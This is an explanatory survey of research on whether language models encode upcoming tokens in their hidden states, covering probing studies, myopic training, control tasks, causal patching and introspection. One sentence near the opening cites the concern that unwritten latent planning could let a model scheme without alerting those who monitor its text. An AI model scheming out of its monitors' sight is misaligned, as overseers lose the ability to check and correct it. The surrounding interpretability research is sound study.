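# Evidence that language models represent upcoming tokens before emitting them

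## What would it mean for a language model to know what it is about to write?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run one repeatedly, adding a small piece of text each time until the answer is complete. This procedure does not require the network to work out the end of a sentence before starting it. Yet researchers have found internal states in several models that carry information about words the model has not yet written, and in some cases they have changed the later word by changing the state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that such unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text. The findings also raise the question of whether a model knows what it is about to write. A person halfway through a sentence usually knows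 roughly where it is going. An internal state might give a model similar knowledge, or it might merely cause the words.

### How a language model writes

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Researchers call the vector at one token position after one layer a hidden state. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the process like this:

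$$r_i^0 = h^0(x_i), \qquad r_i^k = h^k(r_1^{k-1}, \dots, r_i^{k-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $r_i^k$ is the hidden state at that position after layer $k$, and $h^k$ is the computation that layer $k$ performs. The list in the last bracket stops at position $i$, so a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two main parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes them as attention, which moves information between positions, and a component that processes information within each position. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A simple procedure outside the network then picks a token,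 either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next forward pass runs on the longer text.

Because attention runs only backwards, the hidden states at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, and every later position can use them. For example, what the network computed at the end of one line of a poem remains available throughout the next. Random sampling, however, limits how much any hidden state can determine. A state can make a later word very likely, but if the model samples an unlikely token before that word, the line may end differently.

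### Why a good next word can depend on a later one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to finish a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense, and few words do both. "Habit" also rhymes, but "like a starving habit" makes no sense. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give a line that works with "habit": "His hunger was a powerful habit". "Like" is a good fourth word if the line will end in "rabbit", but "a" is better if it will end in "habit", so the best fourth word depends on a word that comes two or three places later.

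A model could improvise such a line, picking each word because it follows well from the words before and looking for a rhyme only at the end, when it might find none that fits. Or it could settle on a likely rhyme early and write towards it, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded Claude 3.5 Haiku did here.

Hanna and Ameisen split the second method into two parts. In forward planning, the model has an internal state that represents a later word and helps cause the model to write it. In backward planning, the same state also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Forward planning can occur without backward planning, as in their example of a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning.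 But the word "is" would follow whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't help produce it.

Maar and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, where the plan appears in the model's output, as in an outline, from implicit planning, where it exists only in hidden states. Implicit planning is the harder case, both for monitoring a model and for determining what it knows.

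### How next-token training can favour looking ahead

Developers train a language model to predict the next token at every position in existing text. The training procedure computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the total loss. Rofin and colleagues remark that one could reasonably expect a model trained this way to keep only the information that helps predict the immediate next token.

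Attention is the reason this expectation can fail. The prediction at a later position draws on hidden states at earlier positions, so the loss at the later position depends on what the network computed earlier, and training adjusts that earlier computation too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by treating the weights at each position as if they were a separate copy. The gradient, meaning the direction of adjustment, is then a double sum:

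$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights at position $i$. The terms with $j = i$ reward a good prediction of the next token, while those with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ that improves predictions at later positions.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next token is probably just "is". The post also points out that pretraining rewards a model for anticipating what an author wrote, but not for writing tokens that would make the rest easier to predict, because the text already exists and the model's own choices never enter it. Anticipating the author may be enough for a model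 to learn to work out rhymes early in couplets. A human poet who has a rhyme in mind picks the middle of the line to suit it, so a network that has worked out the likely rhyme will predict the middle better. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that scores a model's own answers, feeds the model's tokens back into its input, so it can reward an early word for what it makes possible later.

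Wu and colleagues tested how much the terms with $j > i$ matter in practice. They considered two possibilities. Under pre-caching, the network computes things at one position that are useless there but useful later. Under what they call breadcrumbs, the network computes only what serves the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. To distinguish the two, they trained networks "myopically", cutting off the signal from later losses, and compared them with ordinarily trained networks.

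The first experiment used an artificial task on which preparation ought to help. The network read a stream of random numbers $x_n$. At each position it had to output either the current number or, with probability $p$, the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Networks with ordinary training computed the sine of the current number at its own position, although only later outputs could use it. With $p$ at 0.3, their loss was 0.0030, compared with 1.03 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. So transformers can learn to prepare when the task requires it.

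On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. A network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use no information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so earlier hidden states helped a great deal even without being trained to. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as evidence for breadcrumbs in small models. They also found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in Pythia, a family of research models, up to the largest they tried, with 2.8 billion weights.

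Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Myopic training typically cut the probability the model gave to the correct token by about half, compared with about a tenth for GPT-2. The data and networks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that no single figure describes how much language models prepare.

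Rofin and colleagues also identify a route that involves no preparation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful at some positions, the network will tend to carry it out at others where it serves no immediate purpose. They also studied features, which are directions in a model's activity that each respond to one recognisable concept, in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they measured how much removing it disturbed later predictions compared with the next one. The features with the most relative influence on later predictions were less useful for predicting tokens several places ahead from a hidden state. In that model, then, most of the visible information about upcoming tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one, which is a reason for caution about reading plans into hidden states. The result is an average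 over ordinary text in a small model, and it doesn't rule out real planning at particular points, such as the line break before a rhyme.

### What a hidden state can have to do with a later word

Suppose a model has just finished the line about the carrot, and its hidden state at the line break is somehow related to the word "rabbit". That could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

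Knowing an upcoming word could mean that an observer can decode it from the model's hidden state. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict a later token from hidden states. Success shows that the information is present, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that it does not show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future tokens, though the task requires no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

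For a language model, knowing what it is about to write could mean having a planning state, which is an internal state that represents a later word and helps cause the model to write it. The test is to change the state and see whether the line ends differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes encoding evidence, about what information is present, from causal evidence, about what information the model uses.

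Knowing could also mean that the model can use the state to report or judge what it is going to write. A state can affect what a model writes without the model being able to use it this way, as Lindsey and colleagues showed by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The states that produced the answer had no visible influence on this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

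Recent work has tried to define when a model's report about itself is based on its internal states. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires that the report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state in some way before putting it into words. This last condition is especially hard to establish for planning states. A state that represents "rabbit" as the coming rhyme already makes the model more likely to produce the token "rabbit". If someone asks the model which word it has in mind, it may answer "rabbit" for that reason alone, without recognizing that it had a plan.

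### Knowledge without observation

People seem to know their own actions in a way that does not come from watching themselves. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this non-observational knowledge in *Intention* (1957) and made it central to the theory of action. In one of her examples, someone goes to a window to open it, and a person who hears the noise calls out to ask what they are doing. The person at the window answers "Opening the window" without needing to look at their own hands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Anscombe meant to exclude inference as well as observation in the narrow sense, so the person at the window did not work out the answer from clues either.

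Someone who learns from a security camera that they opened the window last night while half asleep knows it from a record, just as anyone else who watched the recording would. Anscombe drew a similar contrast between a shopper's list and the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas a mismatch with the shopper's list is a mistake in the shopping. She also held that a person's knowledge of their intentional action is "the cause of what it understands", unlike, for example, knowing without looking that one's knee is bent. Philosophers still argue over both ideas. Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, accepts the causal claim but denies that such knowledge must always be independent of perception.

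Every token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so it can answer questions about its own text by rereading it, as any reader could. If the text has reached "His hunger was like a starving" and someone asks the model how the line will end, the answer "rabbit" would prove very little, because a person who had seen the first line might well guess the same. The question is whether the model has any source of information about what it is about to write other than the text so far.

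If a language model knows what it is about to write, the obvious source of that knowledge is its hidden states from earlier positions, which attention can reach. The network computes those states from the text, so in that sense they contain nothing that the text did not already determine. But a model's report of its next words could draw on the state that is going to produce "rabbit", or it could be a fresh guess from the visible words. The two will usually agree when nobody interferes with the network, so experimenters interfere to tell them apart. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden states while leaving the visible text unchanged, and checked whether the model's reports followed the alteration, including where in the text it had taken place. The model could not have learned that by rereading the text. The same design would work for a planned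 rhyme. An experimenter would replace "rabbit" with "habit" in the hidden states at the line break, and ask the model for the last word of the next line before it has written any of that line.

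## Can upcoming tokens be read from a model's hidden states?

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used single hidden states from GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to try to recover the next four tokens the model would write. Their running example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". The hidden state at "in" has to contain information about "New", because the model is about to write it. Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether the same state also contains information about "York".

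Future Lens tests four ways of reading upcoming tokens from a single hidden state in GPT-J. The first two are linear probes. One maps the hidden state directly to probabilities for a later token. The other predicts the model's last-layer hidden state one or more tokens later, then uses the model's own output step to convert that prediction into a token. The other two methods use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run. In the first, GPT-J runs on an unrelated phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the state at the end of the phrase is overwritten with the state from "in" in a text that continues with "New York City". If the model then writes "New York City", the transplanted state carried that information. The last method replaces the hand-written phrase with ten learned vectors, adjusted so that the model's output after the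 transplant matches its original output as closely as possible.

The learned vectors worked best, recovering the token after next more than 48% of the time from states in the middle of the network. Linear probes recovered it about a quarter of the time at the same layer. A bigram baseline, which guesses each token from how often it follows the previous one, was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the probability GPT-J gave its immediate next token, and was 26% when that probability was below 30% and 95% when it was above 90%. The method can also show what a state contains about a particular prompt. For example, after "Marty McFly from", a late-layer state at "from" yielded "Back to the Future".

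The 48% figure was measured under fairly favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the less predictable text. In the transplant runs the model also read the tokens already produced, so it had seen "New" before predicting "York". The linear probes did not have those tokens, and they beat the bigram baseline by only a few points. The study covered one model and at most four tokens ahead.

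### How far the signal reaches in ordinary text

*Where's the Plan?* includes a control on general text in its rhyme experiments. The researchers had three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token a given number of places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's five best guesses, and compared accuracy with a baseline that uses only token frequency. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer of any model.

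This method reached only eight tokens ahead, and another method might reach somewhat further. In models of this size, a linear probe over a whole vocabulary has more than 700 million weights, and the researchers had 1,000 passages to fit them on. In GPT-J, too, the learned vectors had found about twice as much as the linear probes.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a probe that is much easier to train because it reuses the model's own output step and adds only a few million weights. They applied it to chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers a question, from Qwen3-32B and from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's twelve tasks. The Qwen2.5-7B model wrote about a thousand characters of working per question, compared with over ten thousand for Qwen3-32B, and its working was more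 regular, so Xu and colleagues treated its look-ahead as an upper bound. Even for that model, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined from there to the eighth. Qwen3-32B scored much lower on every task.

### Reading the shape of a response

A hidden state might contain information about the response as a whole, such as its length or subject, even if it contains nothing about the eighth token from now. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such information at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response: its length in tokens, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal would appear in a story, which multiple-choice option the model would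 pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with seven or eight billion weights, half of them trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained models, predicted lengths and step counts tracked the real ones closely. On the other four properties the probes beat chance, which was 25% for the animals, 20% for the multiple-choice options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties. Probes trained on one dataset still worked, less accurately, on another dataset for the same task. Larger models within a family gave better predictions, up to 72 billion weights. They also applied the probes for animals and for correct answers partway through responses. Accuracy started high, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

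Chance is a weak baseline here, though. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can guess that the answer will run to several paragraphs. The hidden state at the end of a prompt summarizes the prompt, so a probe may be predicting the length from that summary in the same way. Dong and colleagues left open whether the states they read influence the response.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Estimates from models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and those from instruction-trained models were only slightly better. The probes did far better than both. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models encode more about their responses than they can explicitly access. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models made their estimates in a separate run with a different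 prompt, and few people could say how many tokens they were about to write either. Still, it is a first indication that a model can't necessarily report the information a probe can find.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used a stricter baseline than chance. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model, GPT-6 Sol, divided each story into about twelve main events and labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. At the end of each event, the researchers used a probe to predict the labels of later events. They scored the probe by average precision, which is high when it ranks the events that have a label above those that don't.

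The probes beat a baseline that uses only how common each label is, by 0.19 to 0.28 for the next event and by smaller amounts for at least four events ahead in every model. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the text alone, using an embedding of the story so far, which is a list of numbers that a separate Google model computes to summarize a text. The hidden states reliably beat this second baseline only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09. For later events, the probes found nothing clearly beyond what one could infer from the story up to that point. No one has made this comparison for Dong and colleagues' results, and it would probably reduce their margin over chance.

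### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. In one method, they gave the model a text containing only a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states there with those saved from the original text, and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the vector that SONAR, a separate network, uses to represent a passage, and had SONAR turn that vector back into words.

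They scored each result by the similarity of its embedding to the real paragraph's, where 1 means identical. The transplant scored 0.43 and the SONAR method 0.55. A model given no text and no transplant scored 0.20, and one given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. When the model saw the entire preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, it scored 0.82. By this measure, the states at the blank line were about as useful for reconstructing the paragraph as its first five tokens.

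They mostly recovered the subject. A language model acting as judge found that 76% of the SONAR paragraphs were at least in a field related to the original's, compared with 4% for the empty text, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original. The transplant did better on details, at 15%, but often missed the subject entirely. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the start of the response mostly yielded the document's general topic.

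Like chance, the empty text is a weak baseline, because a reader who had seen the earlier paragraphs could guess the subject of the next one. A second experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues is more informative because it tested when the information appears. They had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on set topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and applied the transplant at each token around the break. Over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to assemble information about a paragraph on reaching it, and very little of that information is readable a few tokens earlier.

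### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model plans its reasoning ahead, it might represent the final answer early in its chain of thought. Xu and colleagues tested this with Parity, a task that asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Both of their models count through the list in writing. After each digit except the last, the probe's score for predicting the final answer was at chance, between 0.49 and 0.52. After the last digit, it jumped to 0.97 for the model they had trained on the task and to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In a second task, which requires tracing a path around a loop, the answer also became readable only when the written reasoning had nearly produced it.

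On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often pick out an answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. That answer was right less often than the one Qwen3-32B gives when it has to respond immediately, and much less often than the one it gives after reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early answer as a rough guess, not a plan that the reasoning then carries out. They also found that the length of the reasoning was hard to predict from its opening tokens, except on Parity, where it depends on the length of the list.

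Hidden states can also become more informative about upcoming tokens as a response goes on. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, repeating this 69 times with different starting numbers. They then fitted a linear regression from the hidden states to later guesses. The share of variation it explained dropped steeply the further ahead the guess was. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, the share rose along the list, to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

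Yan and colleagues explain the rise with a Bayesian model of how a language model settles on a response:

$$P(s \mid I, \phi) \propto P(I \mid s, \phi)\, P(s \mid \phi)$$

Here $s$ is a whole response, $I$ is the prompt and $\phi$ is the kind of task. The last term is the model's prior over responses to that kind of task, and the term before it measures how well a response fits the prompt. A prompt written by a person differs from text the model produces, so the model's estimate of fit is uncertain and it relies on its prior. As the model generates more text, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan shifts. On this account, early hidden states predict later tokens poorly because the model drops its first plan.

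The evidence for this explanation is thin. The models wrote these lists without any randomness, and such lists can fall into a repeating pattern, which alone would make the later numbers easy to predict. In a second experiment, the models continued lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Yan and colleagues predicted that the first new number would be less biased if the list consisted of the model's own earlier output. With such lists, Llama's first new number was significantly closer to the true average in three of seven conditions but significantly further away in two. For Qwen, the kind of list made no significant difference.

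### Where structure fixes what comes later

The look-ahead is longer, or at least much easier to detect, when the text constrains a later token. In English, for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a probe modelled on Future Lens to the position where a model is about to write the article. In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than in matched examples with random tokens. This is well above what Pal and colleagues found at the same distance in general text, although that distance is only one token beyond the next, and the researchers kept only cases where the model's own top prediction was right.

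For longer distances the best comparison comes from Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They avoided probes, on the grounds that a probe may work out something that the model has not. Instead they trained a separate network to compress a group of hidden states into one of a fixed set of codes, and measured how much one code reveals about another. The measure is mutual information:

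$$I(A; B) = \sum_{a,\,b} P(a, b)\, \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of code $a$ given code $b$ with the probability of $a$ when $b$ is unknown. The sum is zero when the two codes are unrelated and grows as one becomes more predictable from the other. $A$ summarized the hidden states over the prompt, and $B$ summarized the last-layer state from which the model would choose a later token. The absolute values depend on how the compression is set up, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

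Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar with mostly local rules. The mutual information between the hidden states over the prompt and the model's output was highest for the first output token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. In the second, the prompt listed a network's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from a start point to a goal. Here the mutual information stayed high for later steps. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate step than for the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. The models had the same design in both tasks, so the difference comes from what each task required them to learn.

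Each network in the path-finding task had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On problems that the model solved, its hidden states over the prompt were 7.6 times as informative about the correct path that it did not write as about the decoy. On longer paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. For models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once (multi-token prediction), the ratios were 6.29 and 1.82, respectively. The hidden states therefore contained information about tokens that the model could have written but didn't, so finding a word in a hidden state doesn't establish that the model will write it, let alone that the state helps cause the model to write it.

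Chains of thought fit the same pattern. In the tasks where Xu and colleagues found look-ahead beyond two tokens, such as Parity, the working follows a template, and a model that has counted one digit will write nearly the same phrase for the next. Rhyming couplets combine a template with a constraint on one distant word. *Where's the Plan?* found that probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word far more accurately than a word-frequency baseline, though the word came eight tokens later on average. At that distance, probes on ordinary text had dropped to the baseline. Couplets are easier to probe, however, because only a limited set of words rhymes with the end of the first line, and the state at the line break may just hold a copy of the word to be rhymed.

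## What does successful decoding prove?

Suppose a probe reads the hidden state at the end of the carrot line and predicts "rabbit" several tokens before the model writes it. The model may have been planning "rabbit". But the probe may have computed the word from other information in the state, or the state may encode the word without the network ever using it. Researchers met both problems earlier when they used probes to study grammar, and their remedies apply here too.

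### A sequence that needs no plan

Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows how a probe can do the predicting itself. To write each number, the network only has to read the current one and add two. Its hidden state at 4 must contain the 4, or the 6 that comes next. A probe trained on these states to predict the number three places ahead learns to match the state at 4 with 10 and the state at 6 with 12. It could learn to predict fifty places ahead just as well. The network never computed 10 when it was at 4, so the step from 4 to 10 takes place inside the probe.

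The same can happen with any text that has a predictable continuation. The hidden state $h$ is a function of the text so far, $x$, so it cannot carry more information about a later token $y$ than the text does:

$$I(h; y) \le I(x; y)$$

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used mutual information, $I$, as their measure. A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well the text alone predicts the token. Jung and colleagues made that comparison for stories, and their probe's advantage largely disappeared beyond the next event.

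Information can still be easier to read from a hidden state than from the text. Working out a good rhyme from the raw words takes a language model. If a very simple probe can decode "rabbit" from the hidden state, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to find that rhyme. This argument depends on the probe being too simple to do that computation itself.

### Control tasks

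In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 categories. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units labelled 97.3% of words correctly. They then created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 categories to each word in the vocabulary. Each word kept its category wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so the probe had to memorize them, and it still scored 92.8%. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control.

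Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Selectivity was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also favor different layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity. This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word and so to memorize its label.

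This measure is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, explains it in the same terms. But a control only helps if it tests for the shortcut available to a particular probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would lead a model to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

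When a probe predicts a couplet's rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, the likely shortcut is the word at the end of the first line. The probe could have learned in training that "grab it" tends to go with "rabbit", so the hidden state would only need to encode "grab it". A control could pair each line-ending word with an arbitrary word and train a probe to predict that word from the line break. If the probe succeeded, the hidden state would encode the end of the first line and the probe would have learned the pairings.

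Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The control therefore rewards pure memorization and is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective of those compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. A low control score is thus good evidence that the probe isn't doing the predicting, but a high score could have more than one cause.

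Researchers who design their own task can avoid this problem by choosing a target that the probe can't compute. Wu and colleagues did this with their stream of random numbers by probing for the sine of ten times the current number, which has practically no linear relationship to the number. A linear probe can't calculate that sine, so if it finds the sine in a hidden state, the network must have computed it.

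### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state may contain information about a later token because the network prepared it for that token, or because the network computed it for the next token and it is also useful later. Wu and colleagues call these the pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses. The prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" may be a case of breadcrumbs, since GPT-J has to work out "New York City" to write "New", and the same result then helps it write "York".

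Their myopic training removes the incentive to prepare. Formally, the weights $\tilde{\theta}$ are myopic if

$$\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss at position $i$. Its last argument is the weights at that position, and its other arguments are the weights at earlier positions, which the minimization holds fixed. The network can read earlier hidden states, but its training doesn't reward it for making those states useful. Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic network can reach minus the lowest loss any network can reach.

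For the GPT-2 architecture, the gap was only 0.12. The myopic network was better at the beginning of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and fell behind as the text grew longer. To measure how much next-token performance ordinary training gives up to help later positions, Wu and colleagues also trained a second network only to predict the next token from an ordinary network's earlier hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, against 3.28 for the ordinary network, so the ordinary network gave up very little.

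In the Pythia models, the gap began to widen at 70 million weights. Wu and colleagues continued training the released versions on passages of 64 tokens, with and without the signal from later losses. The myopic versions, trained without that signal, therefore started with whatever preparation they had learned in ordinary training, which may have made the gap look smaller than it is. The trend suggests that larger models prepare more, but it can't show how much a current model prepares.

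Rofin and colleagues have since divided the training signal more finely. For a given hidden state, they show that the gradient splits exactly into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the state's effect on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later tokens. The shared part affects the state only through the weights that all positions have in common, and does not pass through the state itself.

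In one of their tests, a network read random tokens and then had to output the tokens that had most often followed the letter A. To do this, it has to mark each position just after an A, although the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. Myopic networks could not learn the task. Rofin and colleagues also studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet probes could read their contents from the network, though less accurately than those of other squares. The shared part of the signal contributed most to the network's representation of these squares, the pre-cached part contributed less, and the direct part had no clear effect.

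However, breadcrumbs and planning are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning if it represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". That representation helps predict the next token, so Wu and colleagues would call it a breadcrumb. Pre-caching can also occur without a plan, as with the sine values, which don't represent any particular later output. The evidence for breadcrumbs in small models suggests that they rarely prepare for later tokens in ways that make their next-token predictions worse, but it doesn't show that later words have no influence on earlier ones.

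### Information that goes unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks retain information that their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with any of the answers. Probes of the trained networks' representations of new sentences could still tell past from present with up to about 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes did no better on networks trained on mixed tenses.

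Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance, and more easily in networks with larger hidden states. These were small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Current models have much larger hidden states, so they probably have more room for such irrelevant information.

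Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they revisited one of Dong and colleagues' tests, in which a probe at the end of a prompt predicts which animal will appear in a story. In Llama-3-8B, their probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the hidden states at the last token of the prompt with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change. The Qwen3 models they tested behaved much the same way.

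This patch covered only the last token, so the model could still use the opening of the story when it named an animal. The experiment therefore shows that the state the probe read had little influence, but not whether the choice of animal was represented elsewhere in the network. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that it was, because phrases such as "a small, curious" would suit almost any animal and require no planning.

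*Where's the Plan?* reports the same gap between decoding and causal effect for couplets. In every model but one, patching the hidden state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, even where probes at that position were accurate. If the line break just holds a copy of the word to be rhymed, later computation doesn't seem to use it.

### Grades of evidence

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, proposes a scheme for matching experiments on future possibilities to the conclusions they can support. It separates the claim that a hidden state contains information about a possible future from the claim that the model constructs that future, and from the claim that the information influences what the model does. The scheme has four types of evidence:

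| Type of evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| K1, alternative specificity | Changes one possible continuation and keeps the rest as fixed as possible | The signal tracks that continuation |
| K2, reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with predictors that use only the prompt, the model's choice or the candidate answers | Those simpler predictors do not explain the signal |
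| K3, prospective computation | Varies how much searching the task requires and measures changes inside the model | The model may be using a particular kind of computation |
| K4, causal intervention | Alters the representation of the future and measures the effect | The representation contributes to the output, provided that the alteration was selective |

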